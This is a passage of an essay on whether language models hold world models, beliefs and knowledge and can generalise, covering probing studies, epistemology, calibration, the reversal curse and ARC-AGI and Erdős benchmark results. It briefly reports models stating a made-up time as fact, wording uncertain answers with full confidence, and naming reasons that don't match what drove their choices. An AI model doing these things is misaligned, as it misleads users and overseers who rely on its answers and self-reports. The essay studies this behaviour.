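In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reexamined the taxi networks and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk network. They averaged its vectors at each intersection, then checked which average a new vector was closest to. This identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

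Next they edited the vector to move the taxi, which was one move from its destination, to a different intersection where the destination was also one move away, but in another direction. The network's output was the right move for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections. The network therefore had a good map and used it to select moves.

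Beckmann and colleagues trace the network's errors to losing track of the taxi's position. The network has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into vectors of 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap. When a taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a move that would be legal somewhere else. In the compression test, both routes led to the same position on the internal map in all 146 pairs the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed.

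This explanation is convincing but incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, success on their detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

Their method also supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about the other two networks. The last column of the table gives the share of intersections they could identify with at least 90% accuracy.

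| Rides used in training | Compression | Distinction (share of differences noticed) | Valid rides when 10% of moves are detours | Intersections identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 99.6% |

The network that almost always found the shortest route had a very poor internal map. It did represent the direction of the destination, which was apparently enough for ordinary rides. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games recovered much more of the board's structure than one trained on championship games.

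That is a worry for language models because people write with a purpose, just as taxi drivers and Othello champions choose their moves with one. But text is far more varied than a set of shortest routes, so we can't infer from the taxi experiment how well a language model will represent any given subject.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Peter Chang and two of Vafa's co-authors from the taxi study tested whether a network that predicts motion has found the law behind it. They trained one on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law says that the force is

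F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The search produced a formula that made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas.

The network had apparently learned to predict orbits without relying on a general law of gravity. But it may still have represented more than sequences of numbers. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the early 1600s, decades before Newton published his law, and Kepler's theory was certainly about planets. The experiment shows that accurate predictions can come from a shallower understanding than we might assume. It measures what the network learns from further training, so it can't establish everything the network already represents.

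People's understanding of physics is patchy too. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat. Many drew a curve, although the ball would go straight. Mary Kaiser and colleagues later found that people were better at picking the right path from an animation than from a drawing. People can evidently have information that helps them recognise a motion but fail to use it when they draw one. Similarly, Claude can use one count of characters to break a line and another to report its length.

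So a few incoherent answers don't prove that a system has no representation of its subject. But the human examples don't justify dismissing the failures of the networks trained on shortest paths. Those networks handled detours about as badly as Ann, the driver who had memorised her routes.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can produce the right output from badly organised parts. They compared small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and the site made variations on them. The others learned to copy the same pictures by gradient descent, the method developers use to train language models.

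The two kinds of network drew almost identical pictures but responded differently when the researchers changed individual weights. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact. In the trained one, similar changes tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it splits up things that belong together, and *entangled*, because it mixes things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same fault, which might make it harder for them to generalise or learn something new.

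This is a hypothesis about large models, since the experiment used tiny networks that each generated one picture. The evidence from Claude is mixed. Its separate states for writing Spanish and for reporting that a passage is Spanish look somewhat fractured, but its representation of France doesn't, because the swap changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent together.

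### A test that could settle it

The best evidence would come from testing a model trained on ordinary language on a subject whose facts depend on one another. Researchers could invent a town and add descriptions of it to the model's training text. The descriptions would give directions between neighbouring landmarks but would never mention most other pairs. The researchers would then find the vectors that encode the church's position, edit them to place the church across the river, and ask many questions, such as how to walk there from the school, whether the walk crosses a bridge, which buildings are nearby, and what to do if the bridge is closed.

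If the model represents the town, one edit should change all the answers that depend on the church's position, including those about pairs the text never mentioned, and leave the others alone. If it has only learned associations between words, the edit should change a few familiar answers and leave the rest inconsistent with them. Researchers would also have to help the model keep track of its place, as Beckmann and colleagues did, before attributing a wrong answer to its map. The result might well differ for other subjects, such as medicine or family relationships, so they would need to repeat the test for each.

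## Whether what a model stores counts as knowledge

A system can represent a country in detail and still be wrong about it, or right by accident. So even if a state inside a model stands for France and shapes its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, the model may not *know* anything about France. On the traditional account, a woman knows that Paris is the capital of France if:

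1. she believes that it is;
2. it is true;
3. her belief is justified;
4. she isn't right merely by luck.

The second condition, truth, applies in the same way to people and models. Neither can know that the capital of France is Lyon, because it is Paris. The other three conditions are harder to apply.

### Right by luck

Philosophers added the fourth condition after Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by accident. Suppose the woman looks at a station clock that has kept good time for years. It shows three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would say she doesn't know the time. If she sends a chatbot a photograph of the clock and asks the time, and it answers "three o'clock", its answer is also true by accident.

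A model can also be right by plain luck. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a commercial model that told a user it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo, although the model had no access to the time. If the user had happened to ask at that moment, the answer would have been true, but few people would call it knowledge.

The model's answer about Paris depends on the facts about France through its training text, much as the woman's depends on them through her schoolbooks, so it isn't lucky in this way. Luck therefore has to be judged separately for each answer, and a model that knows the capital of France may only be guessing when it gives the time.

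### Reasons or reliability

Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Some hold that the woman's belief is justified only if she could give her reasons for it. Others hold a view called *reliabilism*, that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman set out an influential version of reliabilism in the 1970s.

Reliabilism is friendlier to models because it asks only about their track record. An experimenter can ask a model for the capital of every country and count the right answers, without deciding whether the model understands why they are right. Reliabilism also suits the woman, who has probably forgotten who first told her about Paris. If knowledge required her original evidence, she would have lost the fact when she forgot the lesson. (A defender of reasons could say that she has a new one, which is that she remembers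 the fact clearly and has never heard anyone deny it.)

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought it irrational for Norman to trust a belief with no apparent source, and concluded that Norman doesn't know where the president is. Anyone who agrees should also deny that reliability alone gives a model knowledge.

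How reliable a model appears depends on which questions the experimenter counts, since it may be excellent on capital cities and poor on the birthdays of minor poets. But people's knowledge is uneven too, and we don't deny that someone knows the capital of France just because she can't remember birthdays.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) answer the demand for reasons by arguing that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. The training text is one candidate, but a model can't normally consult it again, so the text is in much the same position as the woman's forgotten lesson. A document in the prompt is a better candidate, because the model can quote it.

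### Four requirements for belief

If knowledge requires belief, a model without beliefs has no knowledge. Colin Radford questioned that requirement in 1966. He described a man who insists that he never learned any English history. When pressed to guess the year Elizabeth I died, the man gets it right, because he once learned it and has forgotten learning it. Radford thought that the man knew the date without believing it. Others would say that he believed it all along without realising. If Radford was right, showing that models have no beliefs wouldn't show that they have no knowledge.

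Researchers can measure how strongly a person believes something by paying her for honest forecasts. Suppose she states a probability x that Paris is the capital. She receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is and 1 − x² dollars if it isn't. If her real degree of belief is p, she expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

This is highest when x = p, so it pays her to report what she really thinks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it anyway. They propose looking inside the model for something that marks statements as true or false, and they set four requirements for calling it belief-like:

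- *Accuracy*: it marks statements correctly on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts are roughly consistent, survive rewording and extend to combinations. If researchers can read the model's verdicts on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", they should be able to read its verdict on the two joined by "and".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
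- *Use*: the model uses it, in the way one would use a belief, to work out what to say.

A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has a representation that meets them all.

Herrmann and Levinstein use an earlier experiment to explain why a probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's vectors. The probes did well, but the statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes' training included other negated sentences. The probes had evidently found a property that correlated with truth in the original statements. Negations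 are easy to add, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. For example, researchers can only test with settled facts, and nearly all of those are also easy to verify online.

Coherence is easier to test, because researchers don't need to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't give a high probability to both "even" and "odd". Coherence alone doesn't show that a model represents what is true, though, because a representation of what most Westerners believe might be nearly as consistent.

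The evidence on uniformity, meaning that a model tracks truth in the same way across subjects, is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's vectors that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against a single marker of truth. But they require uniformity mainly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer themselves. They say a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. It would seem odd to say that a person doesn't know where Paris is just because her brain stores geography differently from arithmetic.

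Marks and Tegmark tested for use by changing the vectors that seemed to carry truth, and got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Anthropic's experiments are also evidence of use, since swapping France for China changed several answers at once. Still, use is harder to test for belief than for something like grammar. If a researcher changes a noun from plural to singular inside a model, "are" should become "is". But true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so researchers can't predict how a change of belief will affect the output unless they know the model's goal.

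### Confidence

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things she calls 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be correct. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after later training.

The way models are trained gives good reason to expect that pattern. The penalty in pre-training works like the payments for honest forecasts, because a network does best on average by giving each continuation its true probability. Human raters apply no such rule, and DeVilling argues that they tend to prefer confident answers to hesitant ones. Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most tests give no marks for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

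A model can also be calibrated and still mislead its users. In DeVilling's example, a model is 70% confident about 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right, which is perfect calibration. But it words every answer as "The answer is X", so users can't tell which answers to check.

Calibration matters for knowledge because it provides part of what Norman lacked when he had no indication that his clairvoyance worked. It gives a model some information about which of its answers are likely to be right. Having this information falls short of being able to give reasons, but a model could use it to withhold answers that are little better than guesses. If the information never affects the model's output, it fails the requirement of use.

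### Contradicting oneself

Degrees of belief should also be consistent with one another. Under the basic axioms of probability, for example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, cite their 2025 study, which found that models can't report their confidence in a way that satisfies these axioms.

People break the axioms of probability too. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. We still say these people have beliefs about Linda. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people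 are incoherent and ask only that a model be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. This seems right, but nobody has said exactly how much incoherence is too much for a person or a model.

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a stranger inconsistency, the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. In a cleaner test, the researchers trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one.

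The failure affects facts that a model learned in training and met in only one direction. If the same sentence is in the prompt, models can usually reverse it, so they can draw the inference but have trouble retrieving what they stored in training. The failure still seems to weaken the claim that models know what they store, because someone who knows that Hawthorne composed the piece should be able to say who composed it. People have a milder version of the problem. A student who has practised French words only by translating them into English may be slow to produce them from the English, though she would still do better than random guessing.

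Researchers have since found ways to weaken the curse. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in reverse order as well as forwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) had a model generate statements that follow from its training facts and then trained it on them, which also helped. The curse hardly matters for famous facts, because people have so often written them in both directions. A model that can answer what the capital of France is can also answer which country Paris is the capital of. The curse is therefore a reason to doubt that models know obscure facts the way people do, but not famous ones like this.

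### Do a model's reasons explain its choices?

Anyone who thinks knowledge requires reasons will want them to be the believer's real reasons, not ones she made up afterwards. Freedman and Toni tested whether models can identify the real reasons for their choices. In one task, a model had to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking it. Neither drug was better on everything. The model then had to name the factor that had mattered most in its choice.

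To check this answer, Freedman and Toni worked out how much weight the model gave each factor across hundreds of earlier choices. They used the formula

log odds of choosing A = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

where each d is how many levels drug A is ahead on a factor, each w is the weight of that factor, and b is any general leaning towards A. Suppose A is one level ahead on efficacy, which has a weight of 1.5, and one level behind on safety, which has a weight of 1. With the other factors equal and no general leaning, the log odds are 0.5, so the model should choose A about 62% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so it is the factor the model ought to name. (These weights are invented.)

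Across three subjects and eight versions of small models, including GPT-5-mini, the formula predicted 80.4% of new choices. The factor the models named matched the one from the formula only 61.0% of the time. When the experimenters replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named symmetry, so they weren't naming factors at random.

Some of the mismatches occurred when two factors contributed about equally. The models' reports differed from the formula in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% when one factor was far ahead. The formula is also a reconstruction and could be wrong, so Freedman and Toni tested 314 mismatches by removing each factor from the description in turn. Removing the formula's factor changed the choice in 59.2% of them, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The formula was usually the better guide, but the models'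 reports had some value too.

People's reports can be just as unreliable. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

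These results don't show whether people or models are worse, because nobody has given both the same test on the same scale. They do show that if knowledge required an accurate account of why one believes something, people would know much less than they think. Choosing a drug is also quite different from recalling a fact. A shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings still knows that she is holding stockings, and a model that is wrong about why it made a choice may still know the capital of France.

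### What somebody else believes

One task in KaBLE, a set of test questions by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, measures whether a model can separate what a user believes from what is true, not whether the model has knowledge or beliefs of its own. The user says "I believe that X" and asks, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave this task to ten open-weight models. When X was false and the user said "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", the models were right only 48.3% of the time. They often checked whether X was true and answered that question instead. When the prompt told them not to check facts, their score rose to 80.7%. Much of the original failure therefore came from answering the wrong question. That failure doesn't show that the models lack beliefs,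 and a model that replies "No, because X is false" may know that X is false. A perfect score wouldn't show that a model knows whether X is true either, because "yes" is the right answer in both cases.

### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever think that models such as ChatGPT understand, believe and know things in the full sense. They start with an ordinary observation rather than a theory of the mind or the details of the machinery:

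1. Someone asks ChatGPT what the capital of France is, and it answers.
2. Mental capacities come in a connected network. Answering a question involves understanding it and knowing the answer, and knowing something involves believing it.
3. So ChatGPT understands the question, and knows and believes that the capital is Paris.

This goes well beyond modest inflationism, which treats our habit of attributing mental states to models as evidence that can be overturned. The first step is the easiest to attack, because a speaking clock "answers" people who ring to ask the time, yet it knows nothing. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say ChatGPT answers questions are neither speaking loosely nor pretending, but a critic can accept that people mean it literally and still think they are wrong. A better reply is that the clock has only one capacity in the network of capacities, whereas a model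 can also explain its answer, correct a user who says "Lyon", and plan a trip to the French parliament. The argument then depends on how much of that network a model has, and the evidence about coherence and reasons is relevant to that.

Cappelen and Dever also warn against inferring from a model's mistakes that it has no mind. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who notice that humans can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago and conclude that humans don't have minds. The aliens would be wrong, and so would anyone who treated one silly answer from a model as proof that it has no beliefs. But mistakes can show that a system lacks a *particular* piece of knowledge. If a person could say that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* but couldn't answer when asked who composed it, we would wonder whether she had learned that fact.

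They don't expect research into a model's inner workings to reveal its mental states. David Chalmers is more hopeful. In 2025 he proposed that researchers try to read *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler, from what happens inside an AI system. His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of everything the system believes, wants and considers probable. He examined probes and related methods as ways to produce such a log, along with philosophical theories of what makes a state mean something.

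Such a log would need more than current methods usually supply. When a feature for Paris is active, a researcher can tell only that the model is processing something about Paris. The log would also have to record whether the model was stating that Paris is the capital of France, doubting it, or writing a story in which it isn't. If the log showed the model using the same belief whenever it planned a French holiday or corrected a geography quiz, that would be much better evidence for belief than an answer to one question, and it would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use.

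### States that only work like knowledge

DeVilling takes the opposite view, that models have no beliefs, only "knowledge-like functional states". These states produce text that people can rely on as they would on a person's knowledge, and we can criticise that text when it claims more than the model's evidence supports. This is a sensible way to judge a chatbot that invents the time in Tokyo. But DeVilling doesn't argue for the claim that models lack beliefs, and a reliabilist might ask what more these states would need to count as knowledge.

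In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant that models have *instrumental knowledge*, the ability to give mostly true and relevant answers across a wide range of tasks. People usually also have *worldly knowledge*, which means they understand a statement by using a world model, an inner structure that matches the things in the world and how those things affect one another. A translation program might have a lot of instrumental knowledge and almost no worldly knowledge, since it can learn which phrases correspond in two languages without knowing anything about what they describe.

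They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It gave the right answer, a ball on a box, ten times out of ten. Then they asked about a sphere and a cube, and eight times out of ten it said that the cube on the sphere was easier. Someone who pictures the objects gets both right, because the shapes are the same. GPT-4 had apparently been relying on the words. (This was in 2023, so the result says little about current models.)

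Yildirim and Paul treat worldly knowledge as a matter of degree. They cite a study in which the similarities between colours inside language models correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with the similarities people see. They also point out that detailed world models take a lot of computation and that a rough one is good enough for most tasks. People don't calculate friction, for example, when they put a ball on a box. So a language model might have a little worldly knowledge about many subjects and a lot about a few. If so, it is more useful to ask how much worldly knowledge a model has about a particular subject, such as France, than whether it has worldly knowledge in general.

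Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, deny that models have even the weaker kind of knowledge. They say psychologists already use "instrumental knowledge" for what people and animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. They compare a language model to a map, which doesn't know the way home. They argue that a model performs people's tasks and none of its own, so it doesn't really do anything, as Noë concludes about computers in general, and therefore can't know anything.

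But a creature made for someone else's purposes can still know things. People breed and train guide dogs to serve them, and a guide dog knows the way home. Goddu and colleagues would say that the dog also has purposes of its own, which returns to Noë's claim that only a creature with something at stake can know anything. The map comparison doesn't support that claim, because a map differs from the dog in other ways too. A map can't answer a new question or find another route when a road is closed.

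Goddu and colleagues' other argument is that no amount of prediction leads to an understanding of causes, which people get by acting on the world. For example, someone who sees lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red can predict that green comes next without realising that the lights come from a traffic light outside, or knowing what would make them stop. The example does show that predicting and understanding are different, but plenty of knowledge doesn't require understanding causes. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France couldn't explain what made it the capital or what it would take to change it. Similarly, someone who has watched the lights for an hour knows that green follows red, even if she doesn't know where they come from.

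## Whether models can apply what they store to new problems

Someone who has watched a traffic light for an hour can predict the next colour, but if the pattern changed, she would have to work out the new one. Critics who say that storing knowledge isn't intelligence expect language models to fail when they have to do the same, and experimenters can test that prediction by inventing new problems.

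### Falling squares

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles (the 2019 set now goes by the name ARC-AGI-1) for this purpose. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid of coloured squares and the grid it turns into. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to another grid. Here is a made-up puzzle, smaller than most real ones, in which B is a blue square, R is a red square and a dot is an empty space:

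```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
B . R  →  . . R      R . B  →  R . .      . B .  →  ?
. . .     . . .      . . .     . . .      . . .
. . .     . . .      . . B     . . B      . R .
. . .     B . .      . . .     . . B      . . .
```

After the first example, the rule might be that blue squares fall, or that squares in the left-hand column fall. The second example rules out the column rule, because the square in that column doesn't move. It also shows one blue square landing on another. So in the test, the blue square should drop one row and land on the red one, although neither example has a blue square above a red one.

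Memorising this answer wouldn't help with the next puzzle, where red squares might fall instead, or squares might change colour without moving. It does help to expect one solid thing to stop another, and ARC is designed for solvers who already have this kind of basic knowledge.

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. Several models now score 98.5% on it, according to *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In March 2025, the foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, 2025). At least two people had solved each puzzle in it, while language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in the single digits. Eighteen months later, models could solve nearly all of that set too.

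Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the test, warns that even carefully made sets of fixed puzzles become open to overfitting as developers gather training data aimed at them. A model trained on huge numbers of artificial grid puzzles may have seen falling squares many times. That would be one of the ways of "buying" skill that Chollet criticised in 2019.

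### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid, tries actions and watches what changes to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs relative to a human baseline, so a player that finishes a level with many wasted actions scores lower than one that works out what to do.

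ARC Prize (2026) reported that the best AI systems scored 0.26% when it launched the games, and a later revision of its paper gave 0.50%. By September the results were very different.

| Test | Date | Model | Source or conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best model tested | Research paper on the test | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |
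| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC Prize's list | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at release | ARC Prize's revised paper | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC Prize's list, probably Provider Adapter | 100.00% |

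A *harness* is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the conversation when it grew too long.

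OpenAI had shown in July how much the harness affects scores. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the same model scored 38.3%.

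A person who forgot her plans after every move and had only her own notes to go on would play badly too. The 99.9% is therefore the better measure of how well Astra can learn a game, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. Newspapers mixed the two up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize believes a machine with fully general intelligence should manage with the notes alone, which seems reasonable to ask of a machine, though few people could do it.

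ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low figure, but the average is surely below 100%.

The efficiency results are the most damaging to the critics. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

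Counting actions does not measure how much thinking goes into each one, however, and Astra may consider far more possibilities per move than a person does. Developers could also have trained their models on similar games, since ARC Prize publishes some of its games. The rules never involve chance, and each game has a definite goal, which is part of why ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

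Success at the earlier puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games, either. In ARC Prize's list, a DeepSeek model from October 2026 scores 78.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 5.81% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Some of that gap may be due to the harness, but the first score alone wasn't enough to conclude that the model could cope with unfamiliar situations.

### Problems that nobody had solved

People had already solved every ARC game. But mathematicians can supply problems that no one has solved, so a model can't have memorised the proofs.

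*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

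GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Most professional mathematicians would probably solve none of them in three days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 by the end of October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Those proofs didn't have to keep to the $300 budget, so they show what a model can achieve with more resources.

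The dates matter because a model can find a published solution instead of producing its own. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom objected that the model had found published solutions that he himself hadn't known about. That is useful, but a very good library catalogue could do the same. Searching the literature couldn't have produced proofs of the conjectures that were still open in August 2026, because there were no published proofs to find.

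The new proofs may well only recombine known techniques, as a defender of the library comparison might say, but so do most proofs by mathematicians. The comparison holds only if working out which of thousands of techniques will solve an open problem, and fitting them together without a mistake, is a kind of retrieval, and by that standard most mathematicians only retrieve things too.

### Which part of the criticism survives

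The critics were right that storing knowledge is different from being able to use it on a new problem, but their forecast has held up much less well. Farrell and colleagues didn't expect more data and computing power to enable large models to build new models of the world, yet ARC Prize describes Astra writing down the rules of an unfamiliar game in its own compact notation and using them to plan its moves.

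A critic could reply that the forecast wasn't about systems like Astra. The language models that scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 had learned mainly by predicting text, and developers have since given models a lot of practice at solving problems and checking the results. This is a fair defence of a narrow forecast about text prediction, but it doesn't justify dismissing today's chatbots for being language models.

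Chollet's definition of intelligence gives the critic a better argument, because it measures how much experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. A model trained on ten trillion tokens gets roughly 7.5 trillion words, about 75,000 times as many.

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on 100 million words or fewer. In its first year, the winning models did better than some models trained on trillions of words, on tests that mostly covered grammar and simple comprehension. So a network can learn a good deal of language from about as many words as a child encounters. But nobody seems to have shown that a network trained on so little text can also play unfamiliar games or prove theorems.

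Counting words isn't an entirely fair comparison. A child also sees and handles the things that people talk about, asks questions, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The model, for its part, learns tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages from its trillions of words, which is far more than any child learns. Even with generous allowances for these differences, it's hard to fully explain a factor of 75,000.

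The critic is right about the training process, which needs an enormous amount of data to turn random weights into a model. But the critic seems to be wrong about the trained model, which masters a new game in fewer actions than most people. Practice on similar games would lower the trained model's rating on Chollet's formula, though, and outsiders don't know how much of this practice the developers supplied.

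The gap also looks wide in terms of cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed, so the same sum would have paid for more than 1,000 human attempts. But prices fall quickly, and cost, like energy use, is a poor measure of intelligence.

### Learning that lasts

A person who had played fifty games would be better at the fifty-first. Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so unless some software has saved notes from earlier games, it starts the fifty-first exactly as it started the first.

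Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't require permanent learning, though some critics think a system that can't learn permanently can't be intelligent. *PotARCin* (2026) uses Chollet's term "skill acquisition" to mean working out a rule from the examples in a single ARC puzzle, not learning that continues from one puzzle to the next.

Some people can think but can't form lasting memories of what happens to them. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form such memories in 1953, when a surgeon removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy. He could follow a conversation and solve problems, and he scored above average on an intelligence test, but minutes later he would not remember taking it. He could still improve at physical skills, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, without remembering the practice. Nobody concluded that he wasn't intelligent. Like a trained model, he was drawing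 on what he had learned earlier.

His life was still badly restricted, and the comparison suggests where a fixed model should fall short. It can perform brilliantly on its first day in a job but won't improve over the next year, except through what it can get from its notes.

Notes may greatly improve a model's performance. Agno, which makes software for running AI agents, had a small Google model play the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that the model scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 with notes written by GPT-5.6. Agno produced these figures itself. If the notes described the same games, they were closer to a walkthrough than to general lessons. A better test would supply notes from one set of games and score the model on a different set.

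### Right definitions and wrong examples

Even on familiar subjects, a model may be able to define a concept but not apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, produce or edit examples of them. The models usually defined the concepts correctly but often got the examples wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it said no.

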